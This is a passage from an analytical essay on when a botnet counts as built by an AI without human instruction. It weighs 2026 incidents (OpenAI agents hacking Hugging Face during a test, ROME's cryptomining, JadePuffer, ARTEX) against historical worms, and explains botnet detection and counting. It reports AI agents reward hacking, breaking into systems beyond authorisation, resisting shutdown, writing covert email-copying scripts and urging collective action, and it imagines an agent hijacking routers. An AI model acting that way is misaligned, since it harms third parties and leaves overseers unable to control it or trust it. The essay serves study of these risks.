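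The FBI's alert is about the speed of attacks and the skill they require. In a passage quoted in The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026), the FBI says the software lets people "with minimal technical expertise" attack many targets at once. This doesn't imply that the agents chose to attack. The known attacks listed in iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026) all had people behind them, including a Chinese espionage group and a South Korean gang accused of stealing 8.2 million records from more than 90 organisations. Police arrested seven suspects in the gang's case, and one would expect arrests to be an effective remedy when an AI hacks on request.

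ARTEX also shows how easily a large number can be taken as evidence of a botnet. After an attack on customers of ConnectWise, a backup provider, The Vanguard USA wrote that the attackers had gained access to more than 2,250 tenants (separate customer environments within a shared cloud service). NDTV Profit reported only attempted sign-ins to that many. The iAfrica list also refers to attempts, and says that the security company Huntress identified at least 162 compromised environments. Even these would count as 162 bots only if the attackers could keep giving orders to computers inside them.

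Amazon's researchers, whom The Vanguard USA also cites, saw ARTEX agents in a campaign that used stolen keys to AI services to run the search for more keys. Symantec thought that its captured agent was meant to sustain itself in much the same way. Such an operation could continue after its operator ran out of money, and perhaps after he lost interest. If one of these agents built a botnet of a million machines that nobody could switch off, someone who holds the view in this section would have to say, uncomfortably, that it did not count because a criminal had ordered it. They could reply that a botnet can be a disaster without being evidence that AI systems attack people unasked, and that counting both kinds of case together would make it harder to see how often unasked attacks happen.

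### When the AI adds a botnet to an ordered break-in

The view is least clear when an operator orders one crime and the agent also commits another. Suppose a thief tells an agent to copy a hotel chain's customer file. The agent gets the file, but it also installs a program on 300 of the chain's computers that makes them report to a server the agent controls. It then takes over 4,000 home routers so that its traffic seems to come from ordinary households. The thief never mentioned a botnet and finds out about it a month later.

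Under the scam question's wording, adapted to break-ins, nothing in the incident would count, because the thief had instructed the agent to do something illegal. Under the MIT-based wording, the router break-ins would count, because the test is whether anyone told the AI to break into those particular systems, and nobody did. Whether they would count under "without human guidance" is unclear, since the thief guided the theft but not what followed.

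It seems best to divide the machines by what the order covered. The thief asked for a break-in at the hotel chain, so the 300 computers there should not count, even though leaving the program behind was the agent's idea. Intruders commonly want to be able to return, so an order to rob a company plausibly covers the usual means of getting back in. The routers should count under the view's own principle, because they belong to strangers unconnected to the hotel chain and nobody asked for them to be broken into.

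A defender of the blanket exclusion could fairly reply that the thief probably had to wear down the agent's safeguards to get help with the theft, as bandcampro did, and that those safeguards would still have been weakened when the agent turned to the routers. The episode would therefore be weaker evidence of how the same system treats a travel firm that wants hotel prices. That is a reason to record such cases separately from those that begin with a lawful task, but the 4,000 break-ins were still unrequested.

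If the agent had suggested taking over the routers and the thief had agreed, his agreement would have been an instruction, whoever had the idea first. Bandcampro's AI was not acting without instruction when it suggested using the idle bot. It would have been if it had broken into a ninth computer, outside the clinic, without waiting for an answer.

JadePuffer, a ransomware attack named by the security company Sysdig, is the closest real example of the hard case. A human set up the equipment, supplied the first credentials and chose the victim, according to ITPro's *'It's a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading'*, and a language model did the rest. Shivam, in *First AI-run ransomware attack highlights emerging cyber threat landscape*, reports that the agent set the first server it entered to contact its handlers every 30 minutes, then moved on to the database it would hold to ransom.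 If the agent had done the same to a few hundred servers, it would have built a botnet.

Shivam takes the attack's speed as the clearest evidence that no person was involved, since the agent diagnosed and repaired a failed login in 31 seconds. The speed does suggest that nobody typed the repair, but it doesn't show what the agent had been told to do. Sysdig reconstructed the attack from the code that the agent left on its victims' machines. An investigator would need the prompt to determine whether the human asked for that foothold or the agent added it.

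## The view that the system must have left its operators' purpose

On the strictest view, an AI system has built a botnet without human instruction only if the botnet served an end its operators never gave it. The travel firm's agent hijacked 4,000 routers because its owner had told it to collect hotel prices cheaply. He never mentioned routers, but the break-ins served the job he gave it, so on this view the agent was a badly supervised tool acting on human instruction.

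Most people who argue this way were objecting to the word "rogue" after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 while trying to pass a test. Their arguments apply just as well to a botnet, although botnets were not their subject.

### The case against calling it "rogue"

Gulf News' *Experts warn rogue-like AI bots could target critical global infrastructure* quotes Vishal Misra, a professor of computing at Columbia University, as saying that the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do". He says they sent one another messages because training had rewarded them for communicating. In his opinion, no security engineer would have let such a system run. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne and a member of OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, calls the break-in negligence. In Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented'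 Autonomous Cyber Attack*, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute says that people who use the word "rogue" confuse autonomy with a faulty reward function, the scoring rule that defines success for an AI system.

The agents' skill at hacking was also intended. *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that OpenAI was training and testing them on cybersecurity tasks and had loosened the safeguards that normally block dangerous hacks. A developer that teaches a system to break into computers, loosens its safeguards and gives it a hacking test has little reason to be surprised when it hacks.

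Social Europe's *The Hugging Face Incident and the Future of Work* makes the fullest argument for this view. It defines agency as the capacity to originate one's own goals, and proposes testing whether the system can refuse a task because of its own values or interests. At least 30% of OpenAI's tasks were impossible to solve as instructed, and the agents attacked another company to complete them. According to the essay, real agents would have questioned the tasks and tried to break free.

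People also carry out absurd orders, but the essay argues that a person who obeys has to overcome something, such as their judgement or discomfort, while these systems have nothing to overcome. However, a few of the agents refused to join in, on what they called ethical grounds. The essay attributes this to chance, because the same models refused in some runs and took part in others. That is less convincing. People with wavering consciences are inconsistent too, and if every refusal counts as chance, no AI system could pass the essay's test. It is also not obvious that a system with its own goals would seek freedom rather than something much duller, such as more computing power.

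Some critics are less concerned with what the agents are than with who is held responsible. In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) warn that investigators who begin with the model's behaviour may help the company avoid blame. They point to decisions OpenAI's staff made before the attack. On 26 May, a team saw agents accessing the internet without permission and shut nothing down. After an alert on 27 June, staff advised that the test could continue. On 7 July, OpenAI resumed its tests, two days after an alert showed that someone or something had administrator-level control of an internal system.

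This is a strong case for holding OpenAI responsible, but it gives little support to the claim that the agents were following instructions. Responsibility doesn't depend on where a goal came from. If a dog bites the postman, its owner may have to pay even if the dog meant to bite and the owner never told it to.

### The reply from loss of control

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, largely accepts the sceptics' account of what the agents were trying to do. He explains in Hindustan Times that OpenAI asked the agents to do well in an exam, and they decided to steal information from another company to do so. He still describes the episode as a loss of control, because the agents also took over a large part of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure.

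Toner (2026), in *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time*, likewise thinks the agents were pursuing a high score. Toner, a former OpenAI board member, blames reward hacking, the tendency of AI systems to fulfil the goals people give them in unintended ways. She says the best engineers in the world still don't know how to prevent such an incident. If so, "badly supervised" understates the problem, since it suggests that a competent supervisor would know what to do.

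A sceptic could answer that developers can disconnect a test from the internet without curing reward hacking. Joshua Saxe, a security specialist who spoke to Stokel-Walker, thinks OpenAI probably should have done that. But this answer works only for tests. The travel firm's agent can't collect hotel prices without the internet, so its owner would have to rely on it to stay within limits he never spelled out.

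The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) says in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* that people have lost control of an autonomous AI system when they can no longer rely on being able to steer, limit or shut it down. This definition leaves out the system's motives, so a botnet that existed only to collect hotel prices would meet it if nobody could shut the botnet down. The panel does consider motives when it explains how control might fail. Its co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, names three conditions that could lead to a loss of control: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue that goal, and an environment that allows it.

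Nguyen and colleagues see no evidence that the July agents could not be controlled. OpenAI was slow to act, which partly supports this view, because a company that hasn't tried to stop its agents has not shown that it can't. But by the dates they give, OpenAI shut down the research models on 23 July and found one version still running on 29 July. Even if that model did nothing to stay on, OpenAI does not seem to have been able to stop the system reliably.

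The UN definition, however, does not settle whether a human gave the instruction. The travel firm's owner never asked for a break-in, but if he could have ended everything by closing his laptop, he had not lost control. A criminal whose worm stops responding to his commands has lost control of a botnet, even though he ordered its creation. Russell and Toner show that a system can be dangerous while it works on its assigned task. That is a good reason not to be reassured by the sceptics, but a sceptic can accept it and still say that the task came from a human.

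### Three meanings of "its own goal"

Much of the disagreement comes from the phrase "its own goal", which can mean at least three things.

A goal of the system's own can be a step towards the assigned task. *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, like many other works, distinguishes instrumental goals, which are means to an end, from terminal goals, which are ends in themselves. The travel firm's agent chose to take over routers, so that goal was in a sense its own, but it was purely instrumental.

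The phrase can also refer to a habit from training that the system may repeat where it serves no purpose. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI disclosed on 18 November 2026 that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran them. OpenAI suspected, but was not certain, that this was a side effect of training its models to resist prompt injections (hostile instructions hidden in material that a model reads). That explanation doesn't require the agent to have had a use for the emails.

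Finally, it can mean a standing aim that nobody assigned and that the system pursues from one task to the next, finding new methods when the old ones fail. An agent that accumulated hijacked computers whatever job it was doing would have such an aim. Only this third meaning clearly satisfies the strictest view.

A botnet could be evidence of any of the three. The table shows roughly what an investigator might expect from the travel firm's agent in each case.

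| What lies behind the botnet | After the agent delivers the prices | Machines it takes | When its owner switches it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Step towards the task** | It stops using the routers | About as many as the price requests need | It may resist, but only while prices are missing |
| **Habit left by training** | It may keep the routers without using them | Some even when no website blocks it | It resists if training happened to reward staying on |
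| **Standing aim** | It maintains the routers and replaces lost ones | More than the task needs, or machines useless for the task | It may resist even with no work left |

A bot program typically keeps contacting its server until someone removes it, so 4,000 routers that still report a month after the task may show only that the agent didn't clean up. The evidence that it had left its operators' purpose would be stronger if it replaced lost routers, or moved its control server when the hosting company closed the old one. Even then, it might be keeping the network ready because it expected the owner to want next month's prices.

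Computing power gathered for no task is better evidence, and one real case comes close. A team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba found that an agent it was training, called ROME, had begun mining cryptocurrency and opened a connection to an outside computer. PJ Media's *Cases of AI Agents 'Freeing Themselves' and Going Rogue* (2026) relays the team's conclusion that no prompt had called for this and the assigned work didn't require it. The mining diverted computing power from the team's own training, so it did not involve a botnet. If the team is right, the mining wasn't a step towards the task, but it could have been a habit or a standing aim. Knowing whether the agent tried to use the money, and whether it began mining again when it had a different task, would help distinguish the two.

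The Citizen's *UN report highlights opportunities, risks and governance dilemmas of AI* quotes the UN panel's finding that some laboratory systems violated their safety instructions to avoid shutdown. Such resistance may simply be a step towards finishing the job, because an agent that has been switched off can't collect any prices. It is much stronger evidence that the agent has left its operators' purpose if the job is already done.

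CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say* reports that METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that investigated the incident, found that the July agents sometimes urged others to end their own runs for the good of the "collective", even when this set back their assigned goals. It is hard to see how stopping helped an agent complete its own task. Social Europe attributes the behaviour to training that had taught the models to coordinate and help one another, which would make it a habit. An investigator who looked only for self-preservation would miss it.

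### Whether the view names a real difference

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes one attempt to measure goals from behaviour, in which researchers write down an aim that an agent might have and check how well it predicts what the agent does. The travel firm's agent might have aimed to "collect prices cheaply" or to "hold as many routers as possible". Both aims predict the same behaviour as long as every extra router makes the prices cheaper to collect. They predict different behaviour once the agent has all the prices, or once the websites stop blocking it. An investigator who still had the model could therefore rerun the job under those conditions and see whether it kept taking routers.

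*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) objects that this kind of measure gives strange results in some cases and is impossible to compute in others. *The Veto Variable* (2026) partly defends the measure on the grounds that it at least makes the interpretation explicit, because the result is relative to a stated list of aims. That seems fair, but the result then depends heavily on which aims are listed. For example, if the list includes "do whatever training made likely", every possible act fits an aim on it.

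Some of the sceptics' arguments would rule out every case in advance. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, write that OpenAI's system did "exactly what it was built to do". They reason that harmful shortcuts become the logical route when a system has a fixed goal, no legitimate options and only weak norms. This is a plausible explanation of what happened in July. But if an agent kept control of a million routers for five years after its task had ended and fought every attempt to remove it, one could still truthfully say that its training and surroundings had produced this behaviour. If that were enough to show that the agent had never left its operators' purpose, no AI system could ever leave it. People's goals also have causes, but nobody concludes from this that people have no goals of their own.

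Misra's version is better because it can be tested. He claims that training rewarded the agents for communicating, which anyone with the training records could check. If an agent built a botnet and its training had rewarded nothing similar, that explanation would fail.

So the view does rest on a real difference, which affects what to do next. If the agent built the botnet as a step towards collecting prices, cancelling the job should remove its reason to keep the botnet. If it acted out of habit, the habit can reappear in any other customer's job, so the developer would have to retrain the model. If it has a standing aim, it might behave well in its next test only because it is waiting for a better opportunity.

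### Agreement on the facts, disagreement on the verdict

Two of the specialists who spoke to Stokel-Walker disagreed about whether the July agents had gone rogue, although they described much the same events. Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, said they had not. "It was asked to do something, and it did it," he said, though he agreed that the model had cheated. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, said the behaviour was "definitely rogue" in the sense that it went far beyond what OpenAI intended, since hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to finish the task. He wasn't claiming that the model had developed malicious goals of its own.

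Two people could read every record of the travel firm's agent, agree that it took over the routers only to collect prices and released them all on the last day, and still disagree about whether it left its owner's purpose. One says it served that purpose, which was to get low prices. The other says the owner's purpose, like any business owner's, was to get low prices lawfully, and that the agent abandoned it with the first break-in. Better logs would not settle this, because the two readers disagree about how much of what an operator takes for granted belongs to his purpose.

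Anyone writing rules for a botnet question has to choose between these readings. If an operator's purpose includes the limits he takes for granted, then every break-in that a law-abiding operator didn't ask for departs from his purpose, and the strictest view gives much the same results as the previous one, which requires only that nobody asked for the break-ins. If the purpose is only the task as stated, the strictest view is distinct, but it excludes the botnet that Amodei warns about. He imagines a more capable swarm with about the same misalignment as the July agents, which were working on an assigned test. On this reading, a swarm that took over millions of computers to cheat on such a test would still have been acting on human instruction.

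## What earlier worms and botnets show

Arguments about how far a program strayed from its author's purpose are older than AI agents, and one about the Morris worm reached a US appeals court in 1991. That worm and the four later outbreaks discussed here, Conficker, WannaCry, NotPetya and Mirai, show the differences between releasing a program, steering it afterwards and intending what it does, which are easy to confuse. None of the five contained a language model, so none could be an AI's botnet.

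### The Morris worm and the intent to break in

Robert Morris was a first-year graduate student at Cornell when he released his worm on 2 November 1988. According to *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit opinion that upheld his conviction, he wanted to demonstrate that network security was inadequate. He launched the worm from a computer at MIT to hide that it came from Cornell. He meant it to spread widely but quietly, using little computing time and leaving only one copy on each machine. He expected each machine to be shut down every week or two, which would kill the copy on it.

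Morris intended his worm to keep only one copy on each machine, so it checked whether a machine already had a copy before installing another. He feared that other programmers would fake a "yes" to keep the worm out, so he made it install itself anyway on every seventh "yes". The checks happened far more often than he expected, copies piled up, and machines around the country froze or crashed.

*With Microscope and Tweezers* (Eichin and Rochlis, 1989) adds errors in the code to the court's explanation. Eichin and Rochlis, who were part of an MIT team that took the program apart, found that the worm's check for other copies often didn't work. If several copies reached a clean machine within seconds of one another, most of them gave up on the check and became immune to later ones. Even a copy that had decided to quit first went through another round of collecting targets and guessing passwords.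 So Morris seems to have both chosen a bad number and written a program that didn't do what he wanted. The worm did not try to destroy any data, and people noticed it because it overloaded machines.

The usual figure for the worm's reach, 6,000 machines, is uncertain. Spafford's *A Failure to Learn from the Past* gives a range of 3,000 to 6,000, or 5% to 10% of computers on the internet, and attributes it to "some estimates". A few weeks before the outbreak, a speaker at a technical meeting had put the number of computers on the internet at about 60,000. Since 5% and 10% of 60,000 are exactly 3,000 and 6,000, someone probably got the range by guessing a percentage of a rounded total, not by counting infected machines. *Computer Security* (1989), a review by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, gives only the top of the range, "up to 6,000 computers".

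GAO also warned that no federal statute specifically made releasing such a program a crime, so prosecutors would have to use other laws. They charged Morris under a 1986 law covering anyone who "intentionally accesses" certain computers without authorisation and thereby causes a loss of $1,000 or more. Morris argued that they had to prove he intended the loss as well as the access. The Second Circuit held that they had to prove only that he intended the access. Its main reason was that the 1984 version of the law had put "knowingly" before both the access and the damage, while the 1986 version put "intentionally" before the access alone. Morris's sentence of three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050 stood.

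Congress has since added a separate offence for knowingly sending out a program and intentionally causing damage by doing so, as the later text in Open Casebook's *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA)* shows.

Morris did not choose the NASA computers that his worm entered, and he had tried to avoid crashing anything. The court still treated his access as intentional because he had designed the worm to spread to computers where he had no account. By the same reasoning, a standing order to infect whatever is vulnerable is an instruction to break into every machine that the agent then finds. This reasoning fits the view that an AI's botnet counts only if nobody asked for the break-ins, but the ruling is about a person's guilt, so it can't settle whether a program acted without instruction.

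The reasoning that convicted Morris would not cover the travel firm's owner, who asked only for cheap hotel prices, although other laws might. According to the court, Congress chose the word "intentionally" to exclude "mistaken, inadvertent, or careless" access. Morris had ordered the break-ins and was surprised by their effects, but the owner would not have expected any break-ins.

The Morris worm did not create a botnet, because nobody, including Morris, could give orders to the infected machines. His only remedy was an anonymous message telling other programmers how to kill it. A person released the worm but nobody controlled it afterward, so it meets every condition of the view that spreading without human control is enough, except the condition that an AI do the spreading.

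### Conficker, a botnet that was hardly used

Conficker began infecting Windows computers on 21 November 2008, about a month after Microsoft released a fix for the flaw the worm exploited. It spread by itself, as the Morris worm had, but its author also built it to receive commands. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study funded by the US Department of Homeland Security, explains that each infected machine generated a list of 250 domain names every day and tried to contact them for instructions. To send new code, the author needed to control one of those names. Encryption prevented anyone else who registered a name from taking over the machines.

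A volunteer group of companies, researchers and domain registries tried to register or block the names first. The author responded in early 2009 with a version that drew on 50,000 names a day and could also pass updates directly between machines. Nearly a million computers received it despite the group's efforts. In April 2009 the author used this version to install fake antivirus software and Waledac, the spam botnet that Microsoft acted against in 2010. The update removed itself on 3 May, and the author appeared to have rented the machines to another criminal group.

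Conficker infected millions of computers but did little else. A year after its release, estimates of the number of infected computers ranged from 5 million to 13 million, and Shin (2012) analysed data on almost 25 million victims. *Report Details Why the Conficker Botnet Was Abandoned* (Bekker, 2019) states that the worm might still be able to control as many as 500,000 computers more than ten years after it appeared.

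An idle network is still a botnet if somebody can give its machines orders. By that test, the computers with the newer version of Conficker were a botnet even in the months when they did nothing, since the April update showed that somebody could command them. The millions with older versions are harder to classify, because they kept checking for orders but the volunteers prevented any from arriving. It seems best to call these machines infected and to reserve "bot" for machines that somebody can command.

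Infected machines that have lost their controller can quickly become a working botnet again. In late 2008 the security company FireEye tried the same defence against Srizbi, another spam botnet, by registering its domain names before its owners could. After about two weeks FireEye stopped because of the cost, and the owners regained control. If the travel firm switched off its agent and 4,000 routers kept trying to contact a control server that no longer worked, there would no longer be a working botnet, but there would have been one until that day. Anyone who took over the server's address might then be able to revive it.

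In *Researchers*, an InternetNews.com article on Conficker, Roel Schouwenberg of the security company Kaspersky said that the botnet was "autonomous" and "can do whatever it wants". He thought that its creators had abandoned it. "Autonomous" is fair because Conficker went on infecting computers without help, but "whatever it wants" is not, because an abandoned Conficker had no way of finding a use for those computers. It could spread, defend itself against removal and check for orders because its creators had programmed it to do so.

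When The Rendon Group finished its study in June 2010, nobody had publicly identified that author or established whether it was one person or several. The first version checked for a Ukrainian keyboard before it ran, so some analysts suspected that the author had ties to Ukraine and wanted to avoid breaking local law. Others suspected a government, on limited evidence.

The author's purpose was also unclear. Researchers suggested that the author might have intended to rent the machines to spammers, attack critical infrastructure, test the security industry's defences or distract it from more profitable malware. Some thought the publicity had scared the author off a more ambitious plan.

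The strictest view requires an investigator to compare what the botnet did with what its operators wanted. That is difficult with Conficker, because nobody could say what its author wanted even after experts had studied it for a year and a half. An AI agent could be an easier case if the investigator can obtain its written task.

### WannaCry and NotPetya, damage without a botnet

WannaCry and NotPetya, two worms from 2017, were plausibly the most economically damaging cyberattacks ever. *Assessing the Risk of AI Enabled Computer Worms* puts the losses at roughly $1 billion for WannaCry and $10 billion for NotPetya. In April 2017, a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked attack tools that the US National Security Agency had developed, and within two months both worms had used them.

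WannaCry and NotPetya encrypted or destroyed data rather than keeping the machines available for a herder to use later, so neither outbreak is usually thought of as a botnet. NotPetya's makers designed it to limit the damage to Ukraine, but it did severe harm around the world. WannaCry may have spread less than its makers intended, because it contained an accidental kill switch that halted the attack after seven hours.

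NotPetya shows why the location of the damage can't be the test under the strictest view. The worm's effects went well beyond its makers' apparent purpose, but it had no purpose of its own and copied itself wherever its code allowed. If a criminal told an AI agent to take over computers at one country's banks and the botnet spread to hospitals abroad, the hospital infections might be accidental in the same way.

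Financial losses also don't reliably show whether an attack involved a botnet. Conficker infected millions of machines but did comparatively little with them, while NotPetya did about $10 billion of damage without a botnet. *Assessing the Risk of AI Enabled Computer Worms* estimates that worst-case versions of the 2017 attacks could have cost on the order of $100 billion. A worm that nobody commands could therefore cause losses approaching those in Amodei's warning.

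### Mirai and its rival operators

Mirai, which appeared in August 2016, spread by itself and also carried out its operators' commands. It infected cameras, video recorders and home routers, many of which still had their factory passwords, and its operators used the devices to flood websites with traffic. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, by Antonakakis, April and colleagues, reconstructs its growth, mainly from the traffic infected devices sent while searching for others to infect.

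Mirai started on 1 August 2016 with a two-hour scan from a single internet address. The botnet emerged about 40 minutes after the scan ended, and within a minute 834 devices were searching for others to infect. Mirai had infected 11,000 devices after ten minutes and 64,500 after 20 hours. At first it doubled in size about every 75 minutes, more slowly than the earlier worms Code Red (37 minutes) and Blaster (9 minutes). It levelled off at 200,000 to 300,000 devices in September, reached 600,000 at the end of November, and fell to about 100,000 by late February 2017.

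Unlike the Morris worm, Mirai depended on equipment that an operator ran in order to spread. An infected device that guessed a password sent the new victim's address to a central server, and a separate program then installed the malware. No person had to start each infection, but someone who seized the operator's equipment could have stopped that version from growing.

"Lasting" control is better judged by how long the whole network lasts than by how long each machine stays infected. Restarting a device infected with Mirai removed the malware, yet the network stayed at 200,000 to 300,000 devices, presumably because it infected new devices and reinfected restarted ones about as fast as it lost them. A rule that required control of each machine for, say, a month would probably have excluded many of Mirai's bots.

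The peak of 600,000 is also misleading because it includes devices from more than one botnet. Mirai's source code appeared on a hacking forum on 30 September 2016, and other people began running their own versions, some of which competed for the same devices. Antonakakis and colleagues found 33 groups of control servers that shared no infrastructure with one another, although they could not prove that each group had a different operator. The November surge came after a variant began to exploit a flaw in home routers.

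Cloudflare's *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet* refers to Mirai's "peak in September 2016" and also says it had more than 600,000 devices at its peak. A reader could easily conclude that the original botnet had at least twice as many machines as it did. A headline about AI agents could easily cause the same mistake by adding up the machines held by several companies' agents that never communicated.

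Researchers could use the measurements to tell one group of servers from another, but not to identify who was behind them. Antonakakis and colleagues rely on press reports for the identification of Mirai's author on 18 January 2017. Brian Krebs, a journalist whose website Mirai had attacked, made the identification by tracing online names that the person behind the code had used. Police arrested a suspect the next month over the router attack, which had caused an outage at Deutsche Telekom.

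Publishing the code also separated the author's responsibility from the operators'. The attack on Dyn, a company that many websites relied on to direct their visitors, came from a different group of servers from the original botnet's. The author made that attack possible, but someone else asked for it, and the evidence doesn't show that he did. People wrote Mirai's later variants and ordered their attacks, whereas self-copying agents might come to commit new crimes on their own.

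### What an AI agent would change

For nearly forty years, programs have been spreading through computers without permission and without a person starting each copy. Spafford recounts that even earlier, in the late 1970s, researchers at Xerox PARC built worms to do useful work across cooperating machines. A report that something is spreading by itself is therefore no evidence that an AI is responsible.

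The same is true of unintended effects. Morris didn't mean to crash computers, and NotPetya's makers tried to confine its damage to one country. If an AI agent took over a hundred times as many machines as its operator expected, that could still be an ordinary attack that went wrong. Self-spreading programs are hard to test at full scale before release, and their authors have often misjudged their effects.

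In all five outbreaks, a human wrote the instruction to spread. An investigator who found spreading code on a machine could safely conclude that some person had wanted it to spread, even if it took years to find out who. That conclusion could be wrong if an AI agent wrote the code. The travel firm's agent might write a program that jumps from router to router because it needs more internet addresses, and the instruction to spread would then come from the agent. The code could look exactly like a criminal's, so the investigator would have to find out who wrote it and what the writer had been asked to do.

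Quick adaptation to defenders would also lose some of its value as evidence of human direction. Conficker's second version used an encryption method that researchers had published less than three months earlier, and later versions countered the volunteers' defenses one by one. The Rendon Group reasonably took this as a sign that the author was following the security community closely. An AI agent with internet access might do the same without its operator's involvement. But quick adaptation wouldn't prove that an AI was responsible either, since Conficker's author managed it in 2008 without one.

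An abandoned botnet could also become more dangerous if an AI agent ran it. Conficker's machines sat idle because its code gave them nothing to do but wait. An agent that still had a goal and a model to run on could look for a use for machines its operator had forgotten. Nobody would have to log in and give the order, though whether that use counted as the agent's own idea would depend on which of the three views one held.

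An AI agent should be easier to judge than a worm in one respect, because it can read error messages and complaints. The Morris worm could not detect that it was crashing computers, so the crashes are evidence only of its author's mistakes. If an agent's logs showed that it had noticed the damage, worked out that its own program was the cause and carried on anyway, miscalculation alone would not explain what happened next.

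The history of worms gives investigators good reason to look for a person first. According to *Assessing the Risk of AI Enabled Computer Worms*, individual hackers regularly released worms from 1998 to 2005 that infected anywhere from thousands to tens of millions of systems. Better security later made such attacks too difficult for most individuals, and states carried out the recent major ones. If AI makes powerful worms easier to build again, plenty of people will probably be willing to release them on purpose.

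## Detecting a botnet and counting its machines

Someone has to find a botnet and count its machines before anyone can ask whether a person or an AI system built it. The owners of infected machines rarely help, because a hijacked router usually keeps working. Most of the evidence comes from researchers and security companies that study botnets from outside, and they can show that a botnet exists much more reliably than they can measure its size.

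### How investigators find a botnet

A honeypot, such as Symantec's decoy AI service, often yields a copy of the bot program, which investigators can run in isolation to see where it reports and what orders it receives. In *My Botnet is Bigger than Yours (Maybe, Better than Yours)* (2007), Abu Rajab, Zarfoss and colleagues studied botnets that took orders in internet chat channels. They used captured programs to build software that could join the channels as if it were a bot, and tracked 472 channels over 300 days. But a honeypot records only the intruders that come across it and find something they want. A decoy web server would not have detected the travel firm's agent, which targeted home routers.

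Unusual traffic can also be a sign of a botnet. Large internet providers can look for machines that probe many addresses or stay connected to a chat server for a long time, and researchers can collect spam and trace its source. Stone-Gross, Cova and colleagues (2009), in *Your Botnet is My Botnet*, note that such observers usually see only a small part of the internet. These observers also find only the botnets that show the behavior they are looking for.

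The bots in a network tend to contact their control server in the same way, for instance at fixed intervals or with the same opening characters. Investigators who know this pattern can search for other machines that show it, but uninfected machines may show it too. In early 2025, a botnet called Eleven11bot was reported to include 86,400 devices. GreyNoise (2025), a company that monitors internet scanning, cut the figure to probably fewer than 5,000, because the supposed signature was part of a normal remote-management protocol on devices with HiSilicon chips. Shadowserver suspended the Eleven11bot entries in its *Compromised IoT Report*, a feed of infected household and office devices, because of the same doubt. According to Cybersecurity Dive, Nokia's researchers still counted more than 30,000 devices taking part in attacks two days after GreyNoise's correction.

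Domain-name records can also expose a botnet, because bots often look up a name to find their control server. *Kimwolf Exposed*, by the Chinese security research team XLab, reports that one of the control domains of Kimwolf, the botnet made up mostly of TV boxes, ranked second in Cloudflare's list of popular domains in October 2025 and overtook Google a week later. The bots encrypted their lookups to avoid detection, but whoever answers a lookup can still count it. This method works best for very large botnets, and a botnet of 4,000 routers would barely have affected the rankings. The number of lookups also doesn't show how many machines are infected, since one device can look up the same name repeatedly.

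Investigators get the fullest view from a sinkhole, which means taking over the address that the bots report to. They can do this with help from a court order or a domain registry, or by registering the domain names before the botnet's operator does, as the volunteers tried to do with Conficker. They can then record every bot that tries that address, including idle ones. They still miss bots that report elsewhere, and taking over the address may shut the botnet down.

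### Why an address is not a machine

Internet addresses are usually the only way to tell bots apart in these records, and many home internet providers change their customers' addresses regularly. If 1,000 bots each get a new address every midnight, and an investigator logs every address that contacts a sinkhole over ten full days, the log will contain 1,000 × 10 = 10,000 addresses, although the botnet never had more than 1,000 machines.

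If the addresses change at random times of day instead, the total is slightly higher, because each bot is partway through one address when the log begins and partway through another when it ends. Böck, Levin and colleagues show in *How to Count Bots in Longitudinal Datasets of IP Addresses* that a machine that keeps each address for *d* days will use an average of (*d* + *T*) / *d* addresses in *T* days. With *d* = 1 and *T* = 10, each bot uses 11 addresses on average, and the log contains 11,000. The investigator multiplies the number of addresses by *d* / (*d* + *T*), here 1/11, to get the number of machines. Böck and colleagues do this separately for each provider's network, using measurements of how long its customers keep an address.

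The correction assumes that the same machines stayed infected throughout. If 10,000 different machines had each been infected for one day, the midnight log would look the same, and the correction would wrongly reduce the count to about 900. This assumption matters because many bots are short-lived. Most of Mirai's lasted only a few hours, according to research that Böck and colleagues cite.

The researchers tested the method on measuring devices that volunteers had installed in their homes. Each device had a permanent identifier, so the true number was known. Counting addresses gave 1.14 times the true number over a day, 2.06 times over a week and 5.12 times over 28 days. The corrected estimates were slightly low, at 0.98, 0.96 and 0.91 times the true number. The test was fairly easy because these devices stay switched on far more reliably than most bots do. When the researchers made it harder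 by treating each device as seen in only 30% of hours, the estimate for a month was still 0.89 times the true number.

### The Torpig takeover

Stone-Gross and colleagues at the University of California, Santa Barbara, compared addresses with machines in a real botnet, Torpig, which stole bank details and passwords. Each week, Torpig's bots generated new domain names where they would look for their control server, and its operators had not registered all of those names in advance. The researchers registered three weeks' worth, and from 25 January 2009 the bots reported to them every 20 minutes. The researchers' server acknowledged each report but never sent new instructions, because the team feared unforeseen effects on a critical machine, such as a hospital server. After ten days the operators took the botnet back by using a separate program they still controlled, the one that had installed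 Torpig, to distribute a version with different domain names.

In those ten days, 1,247,642 addresses contacted the server, but the team concluded that they belonged to only 182,800 machines. Each bot sent an identifier, normally calculated from its hard disk, and the team counted 180,835 different identifiers. In 2,079 cases, reports with the same identifier disagreed on details such as the operating system, so more than one machine was probably using it. Including those details in the count raised the total to 182,914. The team then subtracted 114 machines that appeared to belong to researchers or other curious people, because 40 ran on the virtual machines that malware analysts favour and 74 sent requests that no real bot would send.

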